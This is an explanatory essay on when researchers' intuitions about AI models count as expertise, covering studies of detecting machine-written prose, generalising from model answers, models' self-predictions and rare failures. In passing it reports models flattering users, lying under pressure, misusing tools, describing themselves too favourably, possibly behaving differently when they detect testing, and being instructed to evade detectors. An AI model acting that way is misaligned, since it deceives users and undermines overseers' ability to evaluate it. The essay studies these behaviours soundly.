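# When researchers' intuition about AI models counts as expertise

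## The Kahneman–Klein account of when intuition can be trusted

In the psychology of judgement, an intuition is a judgement that comes to mind without awareness of the cues behind it. A cue is an observable feature of a situation from which a person judges something not yet observed, as a sailor judges tomorrow's weather from this evening's sky. Some intuitions rest on years of learning and others on very little, but they feel much the same to the person who has them. The difference matters in artificial intelligence because people who work with AI models every day develop a feel for them, which is often taken as a reason to trust their judgement about what current models are like and what later ones will do.

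In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that skilled intuition needs an environment with reliable cues and a person who has had long practice in it. The practice must include rapid and unequivocal feedback on whether the person's judgements were right.

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a researcher at an AI company has worked with language models for four years. She spends a week with a new one, asks it a few hundred questions, gives it some programming tasks, and tells her colleagues that it "feels" trustworthy, more so than the last one. When they ask why, she can say only that it admits mistakes and doesn't flatter. Her colleagues must decide how much to rely on her judgment, which is partly a forecast of how the model will behave on tasks she didn't give it and with users she will never meet. She may have noticed real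 signs of trustworthiness in the model's answers, or she may just be responding to its good manners.

The researcher is judging a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. A language model takes in text and outputs a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. To write, a program picks one of the likely fragments, adds it to the text and runs the function again. In pretraining, a computer repeatedly adjusts the numbers so that the model gets better at predicting the next fragment across an enormous collection of text. The resulting model can continue almost any document in almost any voice. Later training narrows this range. Developers fit the model to examples of good answers, then have it produce its own. Human raters, other models or automatic checks score these answers, and the developers adjust the numbers to make the kinds of answer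 that scored well more likely. The model may have the manner the researcher liked because raters liked it too. Developers don't write the model's behaviour line by line, so even they learn much of what it does by watching it.

### Two schools that expected to disagree

Klein belongs to a school called naturalistic decision making. Its members study experienced people at work, under time pressure and with a lot at stake, and tend to be impressed by their judgment. The school grew out of research on chess. Adriaan de Groot found in the 1940s that grandmasters spot the promising moves quickly, while mediocre players often never consider the best ones. William Chase and the psychologist and economist Herbert Simon later estimated that a master has 50,000 to 100,000 familiar patterns in memory. In the 1980s Klein and two colleagues studied how the commanders of firefighting companies make decisions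 when they have no time to compare options. The commanders usually came up with a single plan, rather than comparing two as the researchers had expected. They imagined carrying it out and acted on it if it seemed likely to work. If it didn't, they modified it, and they turned to the next most plausible plan only if modification failed.

Kahneman came from the opposite camp, heuristics and biases, which studies mental shortcuts (heuristics) and the systematic errors they produce. Its scepticism about experts goes back to a 1954 monograph by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about twenty studies and found that simple statistical formulas predicted better than trained clinicians in almost every one. Kahneman read it in 1955, when he was assessing candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. He felt strongly that he was getting to know each candidate and could predict how the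 man would do. Figures from the officer school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, but he remained just as confident about each new candidate. He used the term "illusion of validity" for confidence in a judgement that its record of accuracy does not support.

Kahneman and Klein worked together for several years and found, to their surprise, that they agreed on most of what mattered. The subtitle of their paper is "A Failure to Disagree". They even agreed on some remedies, such as Klein's premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has already failed and writes down why. Much of the old quarrel arose because each side studied different experts and generalised from its own sample. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, had already pointed out that decision researchers mostly studied experts on human behaviour, such as clinical psychologists, while cognitive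 scientists studied experts in static fields such as physics.

The remaining differences between Kahneman and Klein were largely of temperament. Kahneman admitted to enjoying the comeuppance of overconfident pseudo-experts, and Klein to enjoying stories in which bureaucratic procedure fails. They did not claim that their conclusions were new, but an account of expert intuition is harder to dismiss as one school's taste when the best-known admirer and the best-known critic of such intuition both endorse it. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler (2015) describe a clear consensus in the field that expertise in decisions is real and emerges only under specifiable conditions.

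### Recognition and what it requires

Kahneman and Klein took their definition of skilled intuition from Simon. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information stored in memory, and that information provides the answer. "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition," Simon wrote. On this view, a nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is recognising something, just as she does when she notices that a friend looks tired. The definition makes intuition less mysterious. It also makes it checkable, because there must be something in the situation to recognise, and the person must have had the chance to learn it.

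The first requirement is a valid environment, meaning one with a stable relation between observable cues and later outcomes. A building that is about to collapse in a fire very probably gives early signs, and so does a baby with a developing infection. The best evidence about the babies comes from Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit, which Kahneman and Klein describe. These nurses could pick out infants with life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. The researchers asked them about particular incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Follow-up work with nurses from a different hospital confirmed the findings, which then became part of a training programme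 for new nurses. So an expert may be unable to name her cues, but if her skill is real, the cues exist and a patient outsider may be able to find them. Colleagues could interview the researcher with the "trustworthy" model in the same way.

There is much less hope of skilled intuition about stocks. If publicly available information predicted how a particular share would do, traders would already have acted on it and the price would reflect it. Long-range political forecasting looks equally bad. Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts of strategic and economic events for some fifteen years and found that their long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, arguing that history is too complex to forecast that far ahead. They ask the reader to imagine that the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and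 Mao had been female, in which case the twentieth century would surely have gone very differently, but nobody could have predicted how.

That reading is plausible, but Tetlock's result alone does not establish it. People who forecast decades ahead also get very little feedback, so their failure could come from a lack of cues, a lack of practice, or both. The same ambiguity will arise wherever experts do badly at predicting outcomes that take a long time to appear.

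An environment can have high validity and still be very uncertain. Poker has high validity because a skilled player finds favourable bets more often than a weak one, even though any single bet can lose. A fair coin has no validity, so anyone who correctly calls six tosses in a row has been lucky. Such luck does harm when people mistake it for skill, and Kahneman and Klein name the financial industry as a rich source of examples.

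The other requirement is the chance to learn. Chess masters are said to need about 10,000 hours of practice, although Larrick and Feiler cite players who reached grandmaster level in 3,000, and a small child learns to tell dogs from cats in far less time. Learning also depends on feedback. Larrick and Feiler compare weather forecasters with clinical psychologists. A forecaster who predicts rain for tomorrow finds out the next day whether she was right, by a fixed definition of rain, and does this every working day for years. A clinical psychologist may never learn for certain whether a patient had the condition she diagnosed. People also stop improving when their practice stops challenging them, so 10,000 hours of easy cases will not prepare a doctor for hard ones.

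People with plenty of practice can also face situations that their practice didn't cover. Kahneman and Klein mention firefighters who face a fire in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to the heat shielding of its structure. There may well be valid cues to what such a building will do next, but even excellent firefighters have never had an opportunity to learn them.

Feedback can also be prompt but false. The psychologist Robin Hogarth introduced the term "wicked environment" for a setting in which experience teaches wrong intuitions. His best example, borrowed from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas, is an early twentieth-century doctor who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues with his fingers, without washing his hands between patients. The patients he picked out did fall ill, because he was infecting them. He had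 long practice and very clear feedback. Larrick and Feiler extend Hogarth's term to feedback that is merely delayed or ambiguous, but the doctor's situation was worse for learning, because he grew more confident with every patient he infected, while delayed feedback would only have left him ignorant.

### Shanteau's list

Shanteau collected evidence on which professions contain real experts. He found good performance among livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, accountants, grain inspectors and insurance analysts. Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed poorly. He then asked what the tasks in each group had in common. He thought earlier researchers had paid too little attention to the task, though his theory also includes knowledge of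 the field, psychological traits, cognitive skills and decision strategies.

| Tasks where experts tend to do well | Tasks where experts tend to do badly |
|---|---|
| The thing judged stays the same | The thing judged changes |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour |
| Experts agree on what they are looking at | Experts disagree on what they are looking at |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems |
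| People expect some errors | People expect few errors |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks |
| Feedback available | No feedback |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only |
| The problem breaks into parts | The problem does not break into parts |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare |

Predictability, repetition and feedback are the Kahneman–Klein conditions in slightly different words. The other rows add detail, but the features occur together so often that the list cannot show which of them matter. Some of these features can change. As a craft matures, it gains decision aids and objective methods of analysis, so a task can move from the right-hand column towards the left. In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Armstrong and Sotala later found similar theoretical reasons to expect poor predictions of when AI will arrive.

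A researcher's judgement about a language model has features from both sides of the table. It concerns behaviour, and the model changes with every release, both of which count against trusting it. But she can ask the same model the same question a thousand times, which an admissions officer can't do with an applicant.

### Confidence, and where skill stops

Kahneman and Klein insist that skilled intuitions feel no different from unskilled ones. Even when a person lacks skill at a task, an answer often comes to mind just as effortlessly. Their simplest example is a puzzle from the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? Nearly everyone thinks of ten cents, but the answer is five. A little arithmetic shows this, yet about half the students at universities like MIT and Princeton gave the wrong answer,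 as did around 90% at somewhat less selective universities.

In a joint interview with Klein for McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman said that people feel confident when they can construct a simple and coherent story, regardless of how well grounded it is. Flimsy, repetitive evidence is therefore especially dangerous, because it never contradicts itself. A researcher could easily gather evidence of this kind in a week of friendly conversations with a model if she keeps asking her usual sorts of question.

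In the same interview, Klein advised treating a gut feeling as an important data point and then evaluating it deliberately. Kahneman accepted that people have to follow their intuition under time pressure, but he was warier than Klein of using it on unique or nearly unique problems. This is one of their few substantive differences, and it applies directly to judgements about a new kind of AI system.

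A person may also be skilled at some of a profession's tasks and unskilled at others. Kahneman and Klein called this fractionated expertise and thought it was the rule. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists of professions. Auditors, for instance, may judge "hard" data such as accounts receivable well and do much worse with "soft" data such as signs of fraud. That example rests only on a personal communication from Shanteau, but other examples suggest the same pattern. Weather forecasters do better with temperature and rain than with hail. A financial analyst may be good at valuing a company but unable to judge whether its shares are underpriced. Both tasks involve the same firm and the same vocabulary, so the analyst has no cue that she has moved from one to the other.

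Kahneman thought the illusion of validity arises partly because professionals get ample feedback on short-term judgements, which gives them some justified confidence, and then carry that confidence over to long-term judgements, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous. Klein's experts seemed less prone to this. Engineers, logistics specialists and weather forecasters typically resist questions outside their area, and Kahneman and Klein noted that such professions have standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error. Experts can also be good at noticing that a situation is strange, because what makes it strange is a pattern they can observe in the world. But people, including experts, do not seem to be skilled at telling their own good hunches from bad ones.

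The researcher in the example probably knows a good deal about how a model will respond to the next prompt, since she has guessed and checked thousands of times. She may have been right often enough to also feel sure about a separate question, whether the model will behave well over a year of use by strangers.

### Two standards of expertise

The two schools used different standards for calling someone an expert. Naturalistic researchers mostly rely on the judgment of peers. If the firefighters in a company say that a fire would not have spread as far had X been in command instead of Y, then X counts as an expert there. Kahneman and Klein add that there should be evidence that such a consensus tracks objective success, even if nobody has quantified it. Researchers on heuristics and biases use a stricter standard. They compare a professional's predictions with those of the best available model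 using the same information, and they consider the professional's performance suboptimal if a weighted sum of a few variables does better.

A person can meet one of these standards and fail another. A clinician may predict better than any novice, and deserve her colleagues' respect for it, but still predict worse than a simple formula. Reputation can also be unrelated to performance. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently and even eloquently about the stars but has no success at prediction, and they require that an expert's performance be superior and reproducible. Hambrick, Burgoyne and Oswald (2019), in *Domain General Models of Expertise*, likewise define expertise as a person's objective level of performance in a field.

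AI researchers' intuition is better judged by comparing their predictions with those of a simple rule than by their reputation among peers, because such reputations are easy to acquire in a young field. A researcher can be the best in their lab at predicting what models will do and still be less accurate than a rule as crude as "the new model will do what the last one did".

### Keeping score

Performance is easiest to measure when people attach probabilities to their claims. The two properties that matter then are calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a person is well calibrated, events they call 80% likely happen 80% of the time. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not.

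The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, reflects both. For each claim, take the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the claim proved true and 0 if it proved false. Square the difference, then average over all *N* claims:

Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*p* − *o*)²

A perfect record scores 0, and being certain and wrong every time scores 1. Suppose the researcher makes ten claims about the new model, each at 90%, and seven prove true. Each true claim adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to her total, and each false one adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 0.07 + 2.43 = 2.50, and the average is 0.25. Someone who knew nothing about the model and answered 50% every time would also score 0.25, because (0.5)² is 0.25 whether a claim is true or false. The researcher's overconfidence in the three false claims cancelled out what she gained from the seven true ones.

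The numbers in this example are realistic. According to Larrick and Feiler, people who say they are 90% confident in a prediction are typically right about 70% of the time. Weather forecasters in the 1970s were the well-known exception. When they gave a 90% chance of rain, it rained 90% of the time.

If the researcher had said 70% each time, she would have been perfectly calibrated and scored 0.21. That score is better, but her forecasts still wouldn't have been very useful to her colleagues, because she would have given true and false claims the same number. Suppose instead that she says 60% for each of the seven true claims and 40% for each of the three false ones. Her calibration is poor, because all the claims she rates at 60% are true and all those she rates at 40% are false. But her discrimination is perfect, and her score improves to 0.16. A colleague who noticed the pattern could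 correct for her underconfidence and get excellent forecasts.

"It feels trustworthy" can be scored only if the researcher turns it into claims like these, with dates and with outcomes that someone else checks. The checking matters as much as the arithmetic. The typhoid doctor would have had an excellent Brier score if he had written down his probabilities. Something similar could happen at the AI company. If the researcher's colleagues believe her and test the model less, they will find fewer faults, and her record will look better as a result.

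## Which cues in a language model's behaviour are reliable

Some people can tell when a language model has written a piece of prose. This is the clearest case so far of skilled intuition about these systems, because researchers have tested it against known answers. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read 300 short non-fiction articles, half from American newspapers and magazines and half from language models. Each machine-written article had the same title and subtitle as a human-written one, so readers could not use the topic to tell them apart. The readers labelled each article as human or machine, rated their confidence from 1 to 5 and explained their decision in a paragraph.

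The first batch held 60 articles, some written by people and the rest by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Five people who often used models for writing and editing caught 92.7% of the machine-written articles and mislabelled about 4% of the human ones. Four others, who used models rarely, never or only for other kinds of work, caught 56.7% and mislabelled about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. They were still almost as confident as the frequent users, with an average rating of 4.03 compared with 4.39. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) describes a larger experiment, which suggests that most readers resemble these four. Its participants made 2,318 judgements about news texts and could not tell the output of six families of models from human writing.

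The five experts were not typical frequent users either. Russell and colleagues started with five readers, one of whom edited model-written text every day and scored almost perfectly. To find more people like this reader, they tested ten others who had experience editing such text. Five of the ten failed a short test on articles that most of the original readers had misjudged, and a sixth scored below 90% on the full batch. The headline figure of 92.7% comes from the same articles used to select the experts, so the four later batches are a fairer test.

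| Author of the machine-written articles | Share caught, average of the five experts | Lowest individual score | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (the selection batch) | 92.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.0% | 80.0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o, then paraphrased | 94.7% | 86.7% | 100% |
| o1-Pro | 79.3% | 16.7% | 96.7% |
| o1-Pro, with instructions to hide the experts' cues | 74.0% | 0% | 100% |

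The majority vote of the five experts made one error in 300 articles, labelling an article by o1-Pro as human. Pangram, a commercial detection program, did about as well as the vote and better than any of the five experts alone. The individual experts therefore fall slightly short of the stricter standard of expertise, which compares people with the best available formula.

### The cues and where people learned them

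The experts cited vocabulary, such as *testament* and *crucial*, in just over half of their explanations, and sentence structure, such as the habit of listing examples in threes, in about a third. In others, they cited quotations in which every speaker sounds the same. The four poor detectors mistakenly took any fancy word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine. They also expected people to write more grammatically than models, when the opposite is true.

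About two thirds of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude contained the name Emily or Sarah, but only one of the five experts picked up on such names. Another concentrated on the flow of the article, and another on whether the quotations sounded natural. Because the experts relied on different cues, they tended to make different mistakes, which is why their combined vote did so much better than they did individually.

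The five readers probably had a good deal of training before the study, although Russell and colleagues gave them no feedback and describe the skill as untrained. Someone who asks a model for a draft and then edits it knows the model wrote it, so each draft serves as a labelled example, and a professional editor has plenty of human prose to compare it with. Nobody measured what the five had learned beforehand, but an experiment in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025) makes this inference more plausible. The experimenters showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of texts and told a randomly chosen group the right answer after each pair. That group became more accurate and better at judging how far to trust its own answers.

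Exposure to models alone doesn't seem to be enough. One of the four poor detectors used ChatGPT and other models every day, but for finance and operations. Another was a copywriter and author who had never used a model. Four people are too few to be conclusive, but their results fit the idea that a person needs both labelled examples and a reason to look closely at style.

One expert's skill also failed on a new kind of model, without the expert realising it. While the experiments were under way, OpenAI released o1, the first of a new kind of model that reasons at length before answering, and none of the experts had worked with anything like it. Four of them could still recognise articles written by o1-Pro, a stronger version. The fifth, a copyeditor who used ChatGPT daily, had caught at least 86.7% of the machine-written articles in every earlier batch but now caught only 16.7%. The new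 model used contractions and slang, and the copyeditor took this informality as a sign of a human author. For the final batch, Russell and colleagues collected the experts' cues into a guidebook and instructed o1-Pro to avoid them. The copyeditor caught none of the resulting articles, while the other four still caught at least 86.7%.

As a group, the experts noticed that something had changed. Their average confidence fell from 4.48 on the paraphrased articles to 4.21 on those by o1-Pro, which fits the observation that experts can be good at sensing an unfamiliar situation. Still, the copyeditor's failure shows that learned cues can stop working. A developer can remove a cue with the next release, perhaps without knowing that anyone relied on it, whereas buildings don't start burning differently once firefighters have learned the signs.

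### What one success predicts about another

Recognising a model's prose is a narrow skill. The researcher who called a new model trustworthy was predicting how it would do on untested tasks, mainly from how it did on the tasks she had tried. This kind of inference works fairly well with people. If a colleague can solve university physics problems, one can safely assume that she can add.

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people use a model's answer to one question to predict whether it will answer another correctly. They call the rule people follow in making this inference the "human generalization function". Participants on an online survey platform estimated how likely a language model was to answer a certain question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and then estimated again. The study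 collected 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task, from law and literature to logic puzzles.

For most random pairs of questions, people don't change their estimate. When they do, the changes follow consistent patterns. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey answers, and it could predict fairly well which pairs would change people's minds, with an AUC of 0.81. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen pair that changed people's minds gets a higher score than a randomly chosen pair that didn't, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. BERT's predictions also suggest that people react more to failure than to success. A wrong answer to an easy question makes them doubt that the model can do harder ones, while a right answer to an easy question hardly changes their estimate.

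These are reasonable rules for judging a person, but they often fail for a model. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, correctly worked out an economic quantity and then got a basic arithmetic problem wrong. It kept track of players who swapped positions in a football team, but failed on an almost identical puzzle about the same team. In both cases, people who saw the first answer had become more confident that the model would get the second question right.

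Such errors can make a better model worse in practice. Let *t*(*x*, *f*) be 1 if model *f* answers question *x* correctly and 0 if it doesn't, and let *h*(*x* | *f*) be the share of the questions people give to *f* that are question *x*. Then:

Performance in use = Σ *h*(*x* | *f*) × *t*(*x*, *f*)

An ordinary benchmark fixes the share of each kind of question in advance, so a model that can answer more of the questions can't score lower. In real use, people choose what to ask based on what they believe the model can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine two models that can do all arithmetic. The weaker one can do nothing else, while the stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user soon learns the weaker model's limits and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, all of which it answers correctly. The user then sees the stronger model solve a hard calculus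 problem, concludes that it can do any mathematics, and gives it 100 questions of each of the three kinds. It gets all the single-variable questions wrong, a third of the total.

To see whether this happens with real models, Vafa and colleagues scored people's estimated beliefs against the answers of eight models. If *y* is 1 when the model is right and 0 when it is wrong, and *b* is the person's belief that it will be right, each case scores:

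*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

α sets how heavily wrong answers count. At α = 1, for a user who relies on the model whenever success seems more likely than not, GPT-4 scored highest of the eight models, at 0.569 on a scale from 0 to 1. At α = 99, for a user who wants to be 99% sure of success, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379.

That reversal is weaker evidence than it looks. The best score at the strict setting was 0.392, so the eight models scored nearly the same. The beliefs in the calculation were BERT's predictions of what the survey participants would believe, and those participants based each revised estimate on a single answer. All eight models are also now old. The argument that a more capable model *can* do worse where people rely on it is sound, but the data don't establish how often this happens, least of all to people who work with models every day.

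Two studies offer some evidence about why people generalise in this way. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants expected an AI system's abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't. People also seem to base their expectations of AI on themselves. Participants in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) tried to predict the choices GPT-4o would make on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's.

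### How far success carries over

Someone with long experience of models might learn to generalise better if there is a pattern to learn. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, looked for one in 316 prediction tasks from 31 datasets, on subjects such as medicine, finance and transport. In each task, a model received some facts about a case, such as a person's answers to most of a survey, and had to predict a missing one. In many datasets, GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap version of GPT-4o, had an AUC above 0.9 on some tasks and did worse than chance on others. Differences between datasets accounted for only 19% of the variation in its success. A user who checked the model on a few questions from a medical survey would have learned little about how it would do on the next one.

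Some facts are hard for anyone to predict, so Ren and colleagues adjusted for difficulty by dividing the model's score on each task by that of a standard statistical method trained on the correct answers. The dataset then accounted for 53% of the variation in the adjusted scores. The model did have stronger and weaker subjects, but a person could see them only by separating the model's skill from the difficulty of the task.

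People are poorly placed to predict whether a model will succeed at a task, because the tasks that are hard for a model are often not the ones that are hard for people. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) describes simple statistical probes that estimate whether a model will succeed by reading its internal activity before it begins to answer. The difficulty these probes detect is specific to the model and differs systematically from human judgements of difficulty. This internal activity is a useful cue, but people can't observe it by conversing with the model.

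Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined the term "jagged intelligence" for this unevenness. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) defines the related term "jagged competence" as strong performance combined with failures on particular inputs. Recent models are still uneven. In *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), the best models solved all 80 programming problems in Python or JavaScript, but no model scored above 11.2% on the same problems in any of the obscure languages tested. In *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), three people averaged 96.1% on a set of visual tasks, such as counting regions in an image, while the best of six frontier models scored 10.6%. Claude Fable 5, which scores highly on tests of reasoning and coding, got 3.5%.

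The programming result suggests that the amount of similar material a model probably saw in training is a better cue than how hard a task is for humans. Another cue is how other models did. Ren and colleagues found that the scores of GPT-4o-mini and a small Llama model correlated more closely with each other across tasks than either did with the scores of the standard statistical method. This cue may be less useful for tasks that models can barely do. In the visual tasks, the six models succeeded on largely different items, although they had so few successes that there was little room for overlap.

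A user can also look for patterns in one model's mistakes. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted test questions into groups and found sizeable groups that a model often got wrong. Earlier attempts to teach users such patterns had not fully stopped them from relying on models too much. Stringham and colleagues think teaching could still work if automatic methods for finding the patterns improve. So the environment seems to have some validity, but people don't pick up its cues just by using a model and noticing when it does well.

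### What models say about themselves

One shortcut is to ask the model. The researcher in the example might describe a situation in which a user insists that a correct answer is wrong, and ask the new model how often it would give in. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested whether such answers are accurate. They used nine existing tests of behaviour, covering things like flattery, lying under pressure and misuse of tools, to measure how often each of twelve models misbehaved in different situations. They then asked each model to predict its own rates.

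The measure was the correlation *r* between predicted and actual rates across situations. It is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average *r* |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | +0.04 |
| Its answer to the same question about AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, with its own record in other situations | +0.19 |
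| Its answer about itself, with the exact test questions | +0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, with the exact test questions | +0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, with the exact test questions | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | +0.53 |

Models' accounts of themselves were almost useless when based on a bare description. Seeing the exact questions helped, but it helped just as much when the models were asked about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the answers mostly express a general theory of how AI assistants behave, which the models may have absorbed from text about such assistants. The only consistent effect of asking about "you" was a more flattering answer. Where a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models estimated their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower than a generic agent's. Larger models gave no detectably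 better accounts of themselves, although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

The best predictor in the table uses only the behaviour of other models. It had no predictive value (*r* = −0.09) on one of the tests where models differed most from each other. This matters because a claim that a new model is more trustworthy than the last one is a claim about such differences.

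If the researcher watches how models behave instead of asking them, she may learn less from a week of home-made tests than she thinks. Blandfort and Pawar had a program invent new scenarios of the same kind as those in the tests, and measured how the models behaved in them. The correlation with behaviour in the actual tests was only +0.14, though it reached +0.56 on one test of harmful behaviour by agents. These correlations measure how well one can predict *where* a model will misbehave, so she might still judge correctly that one model misbehaves less than another overall. Some models may also behave differently when they can tell that they are being tested, which the study could not check.

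Models' estimates of their own abilities are somewhat better than their accounts of their conduct. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models for the probability that they would solve each of 1,140 programming tasks, and separately had them try. Every model was overconfident, but most gave higher probabilities to the tasks they could do than to those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling the two kinds of task apart, except among Anthropic's Claude models, which showed some improvement.

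Barkan and colleagues then offered the models a series of nine contracts, each of which paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure. The models could see their earlier results. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the contracts, which was the right proportion, and began to make money. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made almost nothing. On longer programming jobs, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Someone who learned how much to discount one model's confidence would therefore apply the wrong correction to another model, and perhaps to the same model later in the same job.

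Models' assessments of themselves are no more reliable in other fields. Ren and colleagues asked models to rate their own skill at a prediction task and found the ratings relatively unreliable. The pattern of a model's predictions across many cases was a much better sign of whether it would do well. In *SciPredict* (2026), models predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences, and their stated confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

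### Coherence in more capable models

The evidence so far suggests that the cues are weak, but one recent result points the other way. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested whether a model's answers to differently worded questions are consistent with a single belief. In one setting, a model read the record of a game of Werewolf, a party game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf. It then answered 16 questions that all depended on whether a certain player was the werewolf. Some asked for a probability, and others asked for a decision, such as whether to vote against the player or take a bet at given odds. The other two settings were screening patients for kidney disease and forecasting the results of social science experiments.

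Smolin and Wilder assumed that the 16 answers all depended on one hidden number between 0 and 1, the model's degree of belief. They estimated it from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict. They also gave different answers when the same choice was reworded, and often acted only at a higher level of certainty when it was framed as a bet. This effect was largely absent in the strongest models.

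In the best models, a single stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. A researcher who wants to predict such a model's decision can therefore ask it how likely the relevant event is and expect the decision to fit the answer. This is consistent with the finding that self-descriptions predict behaviour poorly. In Werewolf, the model estimates a fact about the game, and its decision depends on that estimate. When a model predicts how often it would give in to a user, its answer may be unrelated to what it does under pressure.

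The finding also has limits. The predictor was a statistical model fitted to thousands of answers, and no person has yet shown the same skill. All the tasks were single decisions about yes-or-no questions, unlike the long jobs that people now give to AI agents. Even within these tasks, the language model's belief could change as it reasoned. When Smolin and Wilder had two mid-range models reason several times about the same case, about half of the variation in the stated probabilities came from differences between the lines of reasoning, and someone reading a single conversation sees only one of those lines.

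Coherence also differs from evenness of ability, which Vafa and colleagues' participants assumed. A coherent model's answers to 16 questions about one patient agree with each other, but they may all be wrong, and even correct answers may reveal little about how the model will do on the next task. If models become coherent faster than their abilities become even, users will get more consistent evidence and may fall more easily for the illusion of validity.

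## How quickly and how truthfully experience corrects a researcher

Someone who misreads a model can still improve if she finds out when she was wrong. The researcher who called the new model trustworthy can find out by talking to it, running evaluations (fixed sets of tasks scored in a fixed way), training models herself and seeing how they turn out, or watching what happens when the public uses models. The table roughly compares these four methods.

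| Source of feedback | Delay | Clarity | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a model | Seconds | Good if she already knows the right answer, otherwise only her own impression | Thousands a year |
| Running evaluations | Hours or days | Good for the score, poor for what the score means in ordinary use | Thousands of tasks per model, but few new models |
| Training models | Minutes for the training score, weeks or months for the finished model's behaviour | Good for the score, poor for what caused a change in behaviour | Many small experiments, few full-sized models |
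| Watching deployment | Days to months | Mixed: ratings, complaints and occasional incidents | Millions of conversations, but few releases |

Chatting with a model comes closest to the weather forecaster's daily practice. But the researcher's claim was about how the model will treat strangers over a year, and the most direct evidence for this comes more slowly and is harder to interpret. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, notes that evaluations are standardised and easy to repeat but often overstate what models achieve in practice. Deployment data cover a much wider range of tasks but suffer from selection effects, since people choose when to use a model.

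How many trials a researcher gets also depends on what she is trying to learn. She gets thousands of chances a year to learn how a model will reply to the next prompt, but only one per release to learn whether a new version is fit for the public. A weather forecaster gets five cases in a working week, while OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in about a year, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

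### Failures too rare to meet in person

Suppose a model does something seriously wrong in one conversation out of every 1,000, at random. The chance that a person holds *n* conversations without meeting a failure is:

(1 − 1/1,000)^*n*

If a model fails in one of every 1,000 conversations, a researcher who holds 500 conversations in a week has about a 61% chance of seeing no failures. She would need about 3,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A million users who hold one conversation each would see about 1,000 failures. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* appeared, and at one conversation each they would see about half a million failures a week.

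The evidence for her comparison with the previous model is even weaker. Suppose she is right that the new model is more reliable, and it fails once in 1,000 conversations while the old one fails once in 500. Even then, if she holds 500 conversations with each, she has only a 47% chance of seeing more failures from the old model. She has a 35% chance of seeing equally many from both (usually none) and an 18% chance of seeing more from the new one.

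These figures assume that failures occur at random and that her conversations resemble everyone else's, but real failures tend to cluster in particular situations. If a model fails mainly in long conversations with distressed people, a researcher who asks it about programming could hold 5,000 conversations without seeing a failure. Clustering can also help her, because if she suspects where the model fails, she may find the failures in an afternoon.

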